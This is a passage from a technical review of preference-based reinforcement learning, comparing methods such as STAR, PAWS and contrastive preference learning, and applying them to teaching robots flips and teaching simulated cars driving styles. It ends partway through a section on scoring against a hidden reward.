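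On the Cheetah, STAR overestimated values by 7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for MRN and 32 per cent for SURF, another earlier method. These figures compare the predictions of the Q-function, which learns from the fitted reward, with returns under the real reward, so they combine errors in the fitted reward with errors in predicting the return.

Removing each part of STAR separately helps show where the gains come from. The first row below shows returns, and the others show success rates in per cent.

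| Task | Full STAR | No cap on the reward gap | No policy penalty | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah, running | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Open a window | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

On all three tasks, removing the policy penalty hurt performance more than removing the cap did. So when there are few answers, improving the training algorithm can matter at least as much as improving the reward.

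### Training on recorded behaviour

Offline methods start with a fixed set of recordings and comparisons. Nobody can compare new behaviour during training, so the algorithm discourages the policy from straying far from the recordings, and the reward doesn't have to change. But the policy can't learn much about movements that aren't in the recordings.

Bai and colleagues also tested an offline version of STAR, using the human labels Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. They report an average improvement of 29.7 per cent over earlier methods on the mazes and walking robots. Compared with DTR, the strongest of those methods overall, the gain was only about 5 per cent in the mazes and 3 per cent on the walking robots. On four arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, below the best earlier method's 79.3.

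### Training without a separate reward

An ordinary offline method may need a reward network, one or two Q-functions and a policy, and errors in the reward carry over into the others. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network by rearranging the target for the Q-function:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If $Q$ is 10, the next state's value is 9.5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then the implied reward is about 0.6. The method adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the Q-function to fit people's choices.

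The method also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, so $Q$ could otherwise grow without limit. On one set of Hopper recordings, removing the penalty lowered the score from 74 to 10.

The method has fewer settings to tune than an ordinary method and less than a tenth as many parameters as the Preference Transformer. Across eight datasets with human labels, its scores varied by an average of 4.8 points between runs, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary reward network. But the implied reward and the policy both change throughout training, which sometimes made learning unstable, and scores often peaked before training ended.

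The ordinary reward network in this comparison also did unexpectedly well. Hejna and Sadigh tuned it carefully and trained it on random sections of the clips. It averaged 87.8 on the four Hopper and Walker datasets, compared with 62.4 for the memoryless reward in Kim and colleagues' tests and 83.7 for the Preference Transformer. Much of the apparent benefit of memory on those tasks may therefore have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned memoryless reward.

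Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the Q-function as well. They start from the idea that people judge clips by regret. If training also favours varied actions, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. Comparisons can then train the policy directly. Ignoring discounting, the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is

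$$P = \frac{e^{\alpha L_1}}{e^{\alpha L_1} + e^{\alpha L_2}}, \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy would take the recorded action, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose each clip has two steps. The policy gives the actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the second 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so with $\alpha = 1$ the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 0.67. If people do choose it, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the other clip.

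Contrastive learning is faster because it is ordinary supervised learning. It trained from camera images in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that fits a reward and then runs the offline algorithm IQL, and it used less than a quarter as many parameters. With simulator states as input, it did better on five of six Meta-World tasks, even with only one comparison for every two clips. With images and the same number of comparisons, the two methods performed about equally.

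Many different policies can fit a limited set of answers, including some that favour actions missing from the recordings. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which keeps the policy closer to the data. With human labels, contrastive learning outscored the method with IQL by 109 to 89 on one Hopper dataset, but scored lower on a Walker dataset, 48 to 72. The researchers suggest that the Walker labels don't fit the regret model, because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance.

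### Using whole clips to update the policy

Comparisons determine a clip's total reward, but not how much each step contributed. A four-step clip with a total of 2 could have 0.5 at every step, or 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Both fit the comparisons equally well, but a policy that trains on individual steps would learn very different things from each.

Aleksandar Taranovic and colleagues address this in *PAWS*, an offline method from 2026. They fit an advantage function to the comparisons and use it only to score whole clips. The policy then copies every action in a clip with the same weight,

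$$w = e^{A/\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the clip's total advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with a total of 0. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates training on fewer clips. The method sets it by choosing an effective number of clips, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Four clips with equal weights count as four, while weights of 8, 1, 1 and 0 count as only 1.5.

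The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on ten Meta-World tasks with scripted labels and ten seeds.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying the recordings | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| Fitted advantage with IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| *PAWS* | 50.8 | 78.3 |

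With 50 comparisons, the two methods without a separate reward did slightly worse than copying, and PAWS was less than a point ahead of the Preference Transformer. PAWS's advantage was clearer with 500 comparisons. Updating the policy from individual steps instead of whole clips lowered its success rate from 78 to 67 per cent. All the figures are smoothed peaks from training. Finding such a peak requires a success test, which someone teaching a new behaviour might not have.

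The recordings also suited the method because they came from four policies of different skill, so most clips were fairly good or fairly bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting individual steps would probably work better if clips mixed good and bad actions. On the Hopper, PAWS had the highest return of the methods tested, but its 637 was less than the 1,000 or so that a Hopper can collect under the standard reward by standing still. *MAPL* (2026) describes preference learning for walking robots as relatively unexplored, because walking involves several objectives at once.

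The PAWS experiments don't include STAR, and the two methods' results are not directly comparable because STAR's main results come from robots that keep producing new behaviour, while PAWS used fixed recordings. But both methods keep the policy close to behaviour already recorded.

### Has the reward or the optimiser failed?

If the trained robot behaves badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to maximise a good one. More comparisons won't necessarily help an algorithm that is stuck, and more training on a bad reward can make the behaviour worse.

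One way to tell whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault is to score a better episode with the learned reward, such as a recording from earlier in training or from another run. Suppose an episode from the current policy has a learned return of 800. If the better episode scores 1,100, the reward ranks the two correctly and the optimiser has failed to find the better behaviour. If it scores 500, the reward is at fault, and people should compare clips from the two episodes. Both episodes should be the same length, because the reward's arbitrary offset could otherwise decide the result.

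Other checks can narrow down the cause:

| Observation | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The learned return rises while the behaviour gets worse | Reward | Compare clips of the new behaviour |
| Predicted returns are much higher than the learned returns that follow | Value estimates | Keep the policy closer to recorded actions |
| A new policy does better when trained from scratch on the final reward | Changes in the reward during training | Relabel old data, or finish training with the reward fixed |
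| A policy trained on the hidden reward also fails | Optimiser or task | Fix ordinary training before collecting more answers |

For the second check, both numbers should come from the learned reward, with the same discount factor. This avoids the mixture of errors in STAR's overestimation figures. The third check can't be used with contrastive preference learning, which has no separate reward to train another policy on.

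A failure can also depend on how long the reward network was trained. Hejna and Sadigh kept the policy algorithm the same and varied only the number of reward-training steps. Policies were worse with too few steps on one set of Walker recordings and with too many on another. Refitting the reward to the same comparisons with a different stopping point is therefore worth trying before blaming the answers or the optimiser.

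## Teaching a flip

Flips are a good test of preference learning because the benchmark tasks have no reward for them, and anyone can see whether a robot has turned over and landed.

### The 2017 backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the researchers taught the Hopper to backflip themselves instead of hiring contractors. They kept the settings from their benchmark tasks, where a fall doesn't end the episode, so the robot could tip over and keep moving.

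The researchers answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or under four seconds each. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, or roughly 31 million actions. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, for a total of 45 minutes, so the researchers watched about 1 per cent of the robot's behaviour and the learned reward scored the rest.

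If the researchers also kept the benchmark schedule, about 225 of the answers were about clips of an untrained Hopper. Probably none of those clips showed a flip, so the early answers could only favour movements that might lead to one, such as tipping backwards or leaving the ground. Training on those answers then gave the researchers clips with more rotation to choose from. A person comparing clips only has to recognise which one is closer to a flip, whereas a programmer rewarding partial progress has to think of these intermediate stages in advance.

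The trained Hopper repeatedly flips backwards and lands upright. Christiano and colleagues write that it does this "consistently", but don't report how many flips it landed or how many training runs they tried. Their evidence is a strip of video frames and a set of videos. The people who judged the flip had also taught it, although readers can watch the videos and judge for themselves.

That is good evidence that 900 comparisons can teach the Hopper a backflip, but much weaker evidence that a second run would work, especially since training on learned rewards was less stable than training on real ones in the benchmark tasks. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach the Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, so the backflip was not an isolated success.

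### The reward written in two hours

The 2017 paper describes the backflip as a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. That is too strong, because OpenAI also published a short formula that makes the Hopper flip. It took two hours to write:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b)$$

| Symbol | Quantity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega$ | How fast the torso turns backwards, in radians per second | Rewards backward rotation and penalises forward rotation |
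| $h$ | Height of the torso, in metres | Makes the same rotation worth more in the air |
| $p$ | Each motor's command times the speed of its joint, added up | Rewards motors for driving the joints hard in the direction they are moving |
| $b$ | Backward speed, in metres per second | Adds a little for travelling backwards |

Everything is multiplied by $\omega$, so a Hopper that jumps straight up without turning earns nothing. Leaving aside the three smaller terms, one full backward turn is worth $2\pi/0.008 = 785$ points, however quickly the robot completes it. Rocking back and forth earns nothing, because the forward half cancels the backward half. To get a high return, the robot must therefore fit as many complete turns as possible into the episode.

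A robot could also do that by rolling along the floor, but the other terms discourage this. A torso near the ground has a low $h$, and a strong push against the ground raises $p$ just when the robot needs to take off.

OpenAI found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons, but didn't say why. Part of the reason may be the relative sizes of the reward's terms. Suppose the torso is 1.2 metres up and turning at 5 radians per second, with the motors idle and no backward travel. The reward is $5 \times 1.36 = 6.8$ per step. Jumping 0.6 metres higher raises it to 7.7. Running one motor at full torque instead, on a joint moving at 5 radians per second, raises it to 9.3. The Hopper can therefore get more reward by thrashing its leg than by jumping higher.

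The formula also has no term for landing. After a bad landing, the robot loses only the points it could have earned from the next flip, so the formula doesn't penalize a stumble that leads quickly into another flip. A person comparing clips can prefer a clean landing or a neat body position without having to score either.

OpenAI's comparison is informal. It consists of one animation of each flip, judged by people who knew which was which. Another hour of work on the formula might have fixed the worst problems, and the hour of comparisons excludes the time spent building the system. Anyone can also rerun the formula with a new seed, while repeating the human experiment takes another 900 answers.

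### From 900 comparisons to 50

In 2025, Bai and colleagues reported that STAR had learned a Hopper backflip from only 50 human comparisons. They also taught the Walker a low marching walk and the Cheetah a prowl and a high jump, using 50 comparisons for each movement. At four seconds per answer, 50 comparisons take a little over three minutes.

The evidence is again frames and videos, with no success count or rating. The paper gives the number of runs for the benchmark results but not for each of these movements.

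*PEBBLE* had already reported a Hopper backflip from 50 comparisons in 2021. The researchers acted as the teachers and compared one-second clips. STAR, which is built on PEBBLE, did much better than it in the benchmark tests with few answers, but the flips don't show a similar difference.

The answer counts don't establish that flips now need 18 times less human effort than in 2017. The 2017 researchers never claimed that 900 answers was the minimum, and they might have had a passable flip much earlier. Nobody has scored the three flips on a common scale, so the 2017 flip could be cleaner or more reliable. The methods also differ in several ways at once. PEBBLE and STAR explore before the first question and reuse old experience, which the 2017 system did not.

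Fifty answers can be enough to teach a flip, and two research groups have managed it. To learn how much the other 850 helped, someone would have to train several Hoppers with 50 answers and several with 900, then count the flips they land.

### A drone that flies loops

Merk and colleagues describe in more detail a related manoeuvre, the powerloop, in which a drone with four rotors flies a vertical loop and turns upside down at the top. Their policy learned to fly consecutive loops in a simulator called Flightmare. It receives 19 numbers describing the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rotation and previous command, and outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes.

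The drone first explored without any labels. A person then compared pairs of 1.25-second clips, and PPO trained the policy between rounds of questions. Every 400,000 steps, the program refitted five reward networks to the answers collected so far. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "can't tell" for 64, which the program replaced, leaving 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, almost five times as long as the Hopper's 900 comparisons.

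A policy can get worse late in training, so someone also has to choose which saved version to keep. The researchers normally chose the version that scored highest under a written reward, but for the policy trained on human labels, the annotator chose. This is realistic for a new manoeuvre, where no such score exists, but it means the same person taught the drone and picked its best version.

The written reward is, in simplified form,

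$$r = 0.5v - 3d - c$$

where $v$ is the drone's speed around a target circle, up to a maximum, $d$ is its distance from the vertical plane of the circle, and $c$ is a small penalty for jerky commands. A drone that circles at 4 metres per second in the right plane earns about 2 points per step. Drifting half a metre sideways costs 1.5 of them.

The researchers used this reward both to generate scripted labels and to score the policies trained on them. The table gives the best score during training, averaged over three seeds. Every row except the first used 1,000 scripted comparisons. The additions are the parts of REC, the method that uses disagreement between reward networks when it predicts a choice.

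| Training method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written reward | 432 | 191 |
| Ordinary preference learning | 239 | 158 |
| With REC's loss | 281 | 187 |
| With REC's loss and exploration bonus | 154 | 174 |
| Full REC, which also restarts the worst network | 382 | 81 |

Full REC reached 88 per cent of the score from the written reward, compared with 55 per cent for ordinary preference learning. The gap between the two preference methods is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. Merk and colleagues credit the loss and the exploration bonus with the largest gains. But on the drone, the bonus lowered the score from 281 to 154, and most of the improvement came with the restarts. With so few seeds, it's hard to say which part of REC matters.

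Even the written reward gave very uneven results. Many of the simulated drones never got beyond an initial half-flip, so a better reward would not have been enough. This is a particular problem for preference learning, because a teacher can't favour a full loop until the drone has come close to one.

The researchers then loaded four policies onto a real 220-gram drone, with no further training. One had been trained on the written reward, one with ordinary preference learning, and two with REC, using scripted labels for one and human labels for the other. The drone flew continuous loops with all four, which is impressive because most preference research is tested only in simulation. However, the flights are weak evidence of which method is best, because even the policy from ordinary preference learning succeeded, although that method's average score in the simulator was much lower. The researchers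 also chose a good version of each policy beforehand and don't report how many flights succeeded or failed.

They also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure-8, with one loop above the other. Nobody wrote a reward for this maneuver. The drone learned it from human comparisons, with the same settings as before, and then flew it in the real world. The learned reward has no memory, but it probably didn't need any, because the drone's position and direction of travel show which part of the figure it is flying.

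The figure-8 is the study's best example of what comparisons are for, though the only evidence is pictures and video. Merk and colleagues say it illustrates how non-experts could specify new skills. They haven't tested that with the powerloop, at least, because its annotator had also written the reward.

### Flips from hand-written rewards

Researchers have mostly used other methods to get real legged robots to flip. One is to write a better reward. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught a front flip to a real 12.45-kilogram one-legged hopper with a knee, an ankle and a flat foot. Its thigh serves as its body.

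Kang and colleagues first rewarded the speed at which the body turns, which is also the core of OpenAI's formula. The robot learned to fold its knee and snap it straight. This spun the thigh at up to 8.7 radians per second, but the calf turned the other way, and the robot never left the ground. OpenAI's Hopper probably didn't learn this trick because OpenAI's formula counts rotation throughout the episode, so swinging the torso back cancels the gain. Kang and colleagues rewarded rotation only during a 0.55-second window, and the robot could fold its knee before the window opened.

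Next they rewarded angular momentum, the amount of rotation in the whole robot. This time it took off, but it kept its leg stretched out and came down before completing the turn. The reason is in the formula for the robot's overall rate of rotation,

$$\omega = \frac{L}{I}$$

where $L$ is the angular momentum and $I$ is the inertia, which is larger when the leg is extended. A reward for $L$ gives the robot no reason to reduce $I$.

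Rewarding the angular velocity $\omega$ itself worked. The robot pushed off, then folded its knee in mid-air, as a diver tucks to spin faster. Angular momentum $L$ hardly changes during flight, so reducing the moment of inertia raised the rotation speed from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second, which was enough for a full turn.

That was still only one of 13 terms in the final reward. Others discourage slipping, abrupt commands and heavy impacts. The researchers added another term to limit the load on the gears after the robot broke an ankle gear landing its second flip. With the new term, it completed eight flips without mechanical failure. People comparing videos would have trouble teaching a robot to protect its gears, because a landing that breaks a gear can look much like one that doesn't.

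The simulator also needed realistic motors. A motor can exert less torque at high speed. A simulated robot whose policy was trained without this limit completed the flip in the original simulation, but when the researchers added the limit, the robot landed before it had turned all the way round. Videos of simulated flips, including the Hopper's, can't reveal this kind of problem.

A simpler reward can work if the robot gets help at the start. Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *EFGCL*, taught an 18-kilogram four-legged robot to backflip with a reward based mainly on how close its rotation $\theta$ is to a full turn:

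$$\rho = e^{-(\theta - 2\pi)^2/\pi^2}$$

This gives 0.02 to a robot that hasn't turned, 0.37 after half a turn and 1 after a full one. A second term rewards standing properly after landing, and others penalize collisions and violent joint movements. Ordinary PPO failed to learn the flip with this reward in a test with ten seeds. The robot loses 100 points if a failed attempt ends with its trunk on the ground, so until it can nearly do a flip, it scores higher on average by not trying.

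Yoneda and colleagues borrowed their solution from gymnastics, where a coach supports the athlete during early attempts. The simulator pushes the robot's front end upwards with a force of 175 newtons for a tenth of a second. Whenever the robot succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time, the program reduces the force by 1 per cent of its original value, until the robot flips unaided. An attempt succeeds if the robot finishes within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of a full turn and within 10 centimetres of the required height.

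With this help, training worked across the ten seeds, and a real robot reproduced the flip. The force didn't need careful tuning. Anything from 140 to 210 newtons worked, while 100 was too weak and 250 too strong. The same trick might help preference learning, since it would put flips into the clips from the start. Merk and colleagues suggest a curriculum that would similarly make exploration easier for their drones, but they haven't tried it.

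### Flips copied from a recorded motion

Motion tracking starts with a recording of the movement, called the reference, which gives the robot's pose at each moment. The policy earns more reward the more closely it follows the reference. The main difficulty with demonstrations is that nobody can operate the robot's motors by hand. Motion tracking avoids this because the reference only has to show the poses, and reinforcement learning finds the torques.

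In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to do consecutive backflips. The reference was an animation, since no dog could be recorded doing this. They also taught humanoid robots to cartwheel, breakdance and climb onto boxes, using motion capture or ordinary video as the reference. Each skill took about ten hours of training on a single graphics processor, and each robot needed only one group of settings for all its skills.

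The policy sees the next pose in the reference and outputs corrections to it. Training concentrates on the sections of the movement where the robot fails most often. Here too, a simulated helping force fades as the robot improves. Sleiman and colleagues report consistent success in repeated trials on the real robots. They argue that a policy trained without a reference is very sensitive to the design of its reward and easily learns unnatural or overly aggressive movements, like the flip from OpenAI's formula.

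Yoneda and colleagues point out that tracking depends on the quality of the reference, and that a good reference can take a lot of work to produce. More recent methods work even with quite bad references. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) began with a reference front flip in which a bicycle robot passed through its own body. They trained a policy to imitate the flip as closely as it could, recorded the result and used that as the next reference. Repeating this gave higher success rates than a single round of imitation. The original reference started on a table and ended on the ground, but the trained robots could flip from the ground and land either on the ground or on a table.

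*Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a humanoid to backflip using a video of a person failing to do one. The policy follows the recorded movement, and an additional reward for completing the task gets it through the part where the person failed. For the evaluation, the researchers defined success by hand to avoid relying on criteria generated by a vision-language model.

Tracking also makes progress easier to measure than preference learning does. *OmniXtreme* (2026) counts a simulated episode as a failure if the humanoid strays too far from the reference or becomes unstable. It also reports success rates for each type of skill from 157 real-robot trials of 24 difficult movements, including flips. None of the flips taught by comparisons has a record like that. But the simulated score measures how closely the robot follows the reference, so an exact copy of a clumsy flip passes, while a better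 flip with different timing could fail.

### Which method to use

None of these studies compares all three methods on the same robot, so any advice has to rest on what each method requires. For a standard flip on a legged robot, tracking is the sensible first choice if a usable animation or video exists. It has produced the widest range of real acrobatics in these studies, and it lets the experimenter control the movement's style without having to describe it in a formula.

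A written reward is better when no reference is available and the goal is easy to measure, such as a full turn followed by a stable landing. It also lets the robot find its own technique, as the one-legged hopper did when it learned to tuck. But it takes engineering time, because each loophole in the formula may become apparent only after the robot has exploited it in training.

Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise a good result but have neither a recording nor a formula, as with the drone's figure-8. They also make it easy to try several versions of a movement in simulation. *PEBBLE*, for instance, taught robots to spin in either direction or wave different legs. If the robot is real, training should probably combine people's choices with written penalties for things a video doesn't show, such as gear loads and motor limits.

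## Teaching a way of driving

Anyone can see whether a robot landed a flip, which takes only a second or two. Driving is harder to judge because a car can arrive undamaged and still have frightened its passengers. Much of the goal is therefore how the car drives, and people disagree about what good driving is.

### Enduro

The driving example from 2017 uses Enduro, an Atari racing game, rather than a physics simulator. The player's car is a picture that steers and changes speed, with no tyres or suspension to control. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the policy and the reward network both received only the last four screen images, with the score and speedometer blacked out.

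For the ordinary game, the contractors first played for five minutes themselves. Their instructions were to favour passing other cars and not getting passed. An untrained policy hardly ever passes a car by accident, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. A scripted teacher gives it little to learn from too, because it calls a tie when neither clip shows a pass. A person can choose the clip in which the car is catching up with the traffic, which helped the policy beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm. It did about as well as one trained on the score with a different algorithm, DQN. OpenAI adds that the Enduro policy learned to recover from crashes.

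The researchers then tried to teach the car to stay level with other cars, a goal that conflicts with the score. The written instruction was to avoid passing other cars or being passed, though having no cars around was also fine. The researchers answered about 1,300 comparisons themselves, which takes one to two hours at three to five seconds each. After 4 million frames, less than a tenth of the 50 million steps in an ordinary run, the car stayed "almost exactly even" with moving traffic for a substantial part of the episode.

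The agent had trouble when the background changed. Enduro's scenery goes through night, snow and fog, and each new colour scheme alters most of the image even if the traffic is the same. Christiano and colleagues don't say whether the reward network or the policy failed. Using the reward network to score a recording of good driving in the snow could have helped to settle this.

They also don't report how large the "substantial" part was, although the share of time spent beside another car is easy to measure. The measurement would have to account for the exemption for empty roads, because a car that found an empty stretch would satisfy the instruction without having learned to match another car's speed.

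### Driving as a weighted sum

In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues taught driving preferences in a simulator where the cars follow a model of vehicle motion (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the details. One reason for using comparisons is that people can show a car how they drive, but not how they want it to drive.

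The reward is a weighted sum of five features that the researchers wrote by hand: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road and closeness to another car. The program has to estimate only the weights. It then computes the driving that maximises the reward, so there is no policy network to train.

Each question shows two ways of driving through the same scene, and the program invents the scene as well, including the other car's movements. It looks for the question that will rule out the most candidate weightings whichever answer the person gives. Suppose that only two features matter, the average speed $v$ in metres per second and the smallest gap $d$ to the other car in metres:

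$$R = w\,v + (1-w)\,d$$

At first, every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The program could ask either of these questions:

| Clip A | Clip B | A has the higher reward if | Ruled out if the person picks A | Ruled out if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 30 m/s, 2 m gap | 26 m/s, 3 m gap | $w > 0.2$ | 20% | 80% |
| 30 m/s, 2 m gap | 28 m/s, 4 m gap | $w > 0.5$ | 50% | 50% |

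The program selects the question in the bottom row because either answer removes half of the candidates. If the person picks the faster car, $w$ must be above 0.5. A good follow-up compares 30 m/s and a 2-metre gap with 29 m/s and a 5-metre gap, which splits the remaining range at 0.75. Ten error-free answers would narrow $w$ to about a thousandth of its original range.

Because people make mistakes, the real method only makes the contradicted candidates less likely. If a candidate gives the chosen clip a total $\Delta$ higher than the rejected clip's, the method multiplies the candidate's probability by $\min(1, e^{\Delta})$. After the person picks the faster car in the bottom row, the candidate $w = 0.3$ has $\Delta = 0.6 - 1.4 = -0.8$, so it keeps 45 per cent of its probability, while the candidate $w = 0.6$ keeps all of its probability.

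In tests with a scripted teacher, this method recovered the hidden weights faster than asking questions about random scenes or choosing them from a ready-made list. The list did just as well when the questions didn't have to describe driving a car could physically do, so inventing scenes helps mainly because a list can't cover enough real driving situations. Invented scenes can also include dilemmas that almost never occur in recorded traffic, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

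### Questions that people can answer

Choosing questions to remove as many candidates as possible can lead to poor questions. If two clips are identical, every weighting predicts a 50–50 choice under the Bradley–Terry formula. Either answer then appears to remove half the probability, the best possible result, even though the person is choosing at random.

Information gain avoids this. It is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For identical clips, the two are equal and the gain is zero. The gain is high when the candidates predict different answers but a person with definite tastes can answer easily. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules on tasks that included simulated driving. Information gain led to faster learning and to fewer wrong answers, especially early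 on.

Computing one question at a time also keeps people waiting. Biyik and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generated questions in batches and found that 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving. The problem was easier than it sounds because the car's speed was fixed and the program chose only the steering. According to Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the car drove erratically before any questions, could follow its lane after 30 and could avoid collisions after 70. Someone who watched it on an empty road after 30 questions might therefore have thought its training was finished.

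### What the user studies found

Sadigh also tested the method on people, who answered ten questions each. The program started from a reference set of likely weights and adjusted it to each person's answers. Each person then rated three driving styles on a seven-point scale. One style used the weights learned from that person's answers, and the other two used slightly and heavily altered versions of those weights.

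People preferred the driving produced by the learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers can change the weights only by a limited amount. Including a fourth option, driven by the unadjusted reference weights, would have shown whether people's own answers improved anything.

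Later studies tried to loosen these limits. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), 15 licensed drivers each answered 70 questions, and their answers trained a neural network to add features to the hand-written ones. The researchers then tested how well the learned reward predicted each driver's answers to 75 new pairs. This test doesn't require a hidden reward, and the scores are comparable because everyone answers the same test questions.

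In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the car asks the user questions during the drive, when the answers would affect what it does next. For example, if it is stuck behind slower traffic, it asks whether to slow down or overtake on the right. In the study, 22 people used this method and two alternatives for five drives each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated their agreement with statements such as "Overall, the car drove in the way I wanted."

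### Recent work without human comparisons

Asking people takes effort, and two newer projects address this in different ways. *QuickLAP* (2025) replaces comparisons with physical corrections and spoken or written comments. If a driver nudges the wheel away from an obstacle, the movement alone doesn't show whether the driver cares about the obstacle or the lane. A language model uses the comment to identify which features the correction was about. In a driving simulator, this reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 per cent compared with using corrections alone or combining the two by simple rules. A correction shows which way the car should have gone, but the person has to be at the controls.

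Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, keep the comparisons but remove the people. Their robot has to cross a space with six simulated pedestrians, each heading for a series of random destinations. A program labels pairs of recorded clips by three rules:

- A clip without a collision beats one with a collision, with a label of 0.9.
- If the clips are equal on collisions, the one with more progress towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7.
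- Time spent too close to pedestrians moves the progress label up or down by less than 0.08.

The robot then trains offline on a reward fitted with a Preference Transformer. Chen and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods and also ran the system on a real TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot.

The labels are meant to capture social norms, but some of their priorities are odd. Because the adjustment for closeness is so small, a robot that pushes through a group always ranks above one that waits, as long as neither hits anybody. Collisions also matter less than the order of the rules suggests. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 and a label of 0.7 to a gap of 0.85. If the network fitted these labels exactly, better progress in three clips would outweigh a collision in one.

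Chen and colleagues argue that human labels are subjective and therefore bias the reward. For collisions, a rule is more reliable than a person. But a passenger's taste is subjective, and a program that applies the same three rules to everyone can't learn it.

### Why driving is harder to judge than a flip

Serious failures are rare. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a crash. Short clips can also leave out the danger. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the impact. Testers can start the car in dangerous situations to see more failures, but the resulting crash rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

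The result also depends on the other road users, because a pushy car looks safe if the simulated drivers around it always brake in time. Sadigh examined this with an autonomous car that predicts a human driver's movements from a learned reward. For a given error in that reward, a program searched for the human behaviour that was worst for the autonomous car. In a lane change, the car avoided a collision until the error reached 0.11 on the reward's own scale, but at an intersection the limit was only 0.025. Sadigh estimated the likely error from 100 comparisons by a person and chose a bound of 0.1, so the model of the human driver was accurate enough for the lane change but not for the intersection.

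Passengers also want different things. Most people in the batch experiments had similar tastes, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes two who didn't. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near-misses and would accept them to keep up speed. A reward that predicted these two people's answers perfectly would make the car dangerous. Learning speed and following distance from each passenger makes sense, but the limits on collisions should be set some other way.

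### Measures of good driving

No single measure covers all of this:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Near-misses, and cars that avoid collisions by refusing to move |
| Progress or travel time | Tailgating and pushing in |
| Comfort, such as the strength of braking and turning | A smooth pass that leaves only a few centimetres of space |
| Passengers' ratings | Rare dangers that didn't occur during the ride |
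| Correct predictions of new answers | Bad driving that none of the test pairs show |

The recordings used in *SPLC* show why a collision rate should be reported with a measure of progress. The robot reached its goal in 76.2 per cent of the recorded episodes, hit someone in 23.6 per cent and ran out of time in 0.2 per cent. A robot that never moved would collide less often if the pedestrians walked around it, but it would run out of time in every episode.

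Adding the measures together creates a new problem, because a good result on one can then make up for a bad result on another. Suppose a driving score gives 1 point per metre and takes away 1,000 per collision. A car that crashes every two kilometres then averages half a point per metre, so it scores higher than a parked car. It also scores higher than a careful car that never crashes but covers less than half the distance in the same time. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the car that crashes every two kilometres would score lower than the parked car, but one that crashes every 20 kilometres would still score higher.

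The writer of such a score can check it by calculating how many kilometres of driving offset the penalty for one crash. The same calculation works for a learned reward, using recordings of a crash and of ordinary driving. Reporting collisions, progress and comfort separately avoids having to weigh them against each other, and a passenger can then rate the acceptable cars to show which they prefer.

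## Scoring a robot against a hidden reward

Judging how well a robot drives takes several measures, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Most preference-learning researchers avoid this problem by scoring the robot with the task's own reward, which they hide from the learner during training.

### A share of what the true reward achieves

The usual test has four steps:

1. Train several policies on the task's own reward, each with a different seed.
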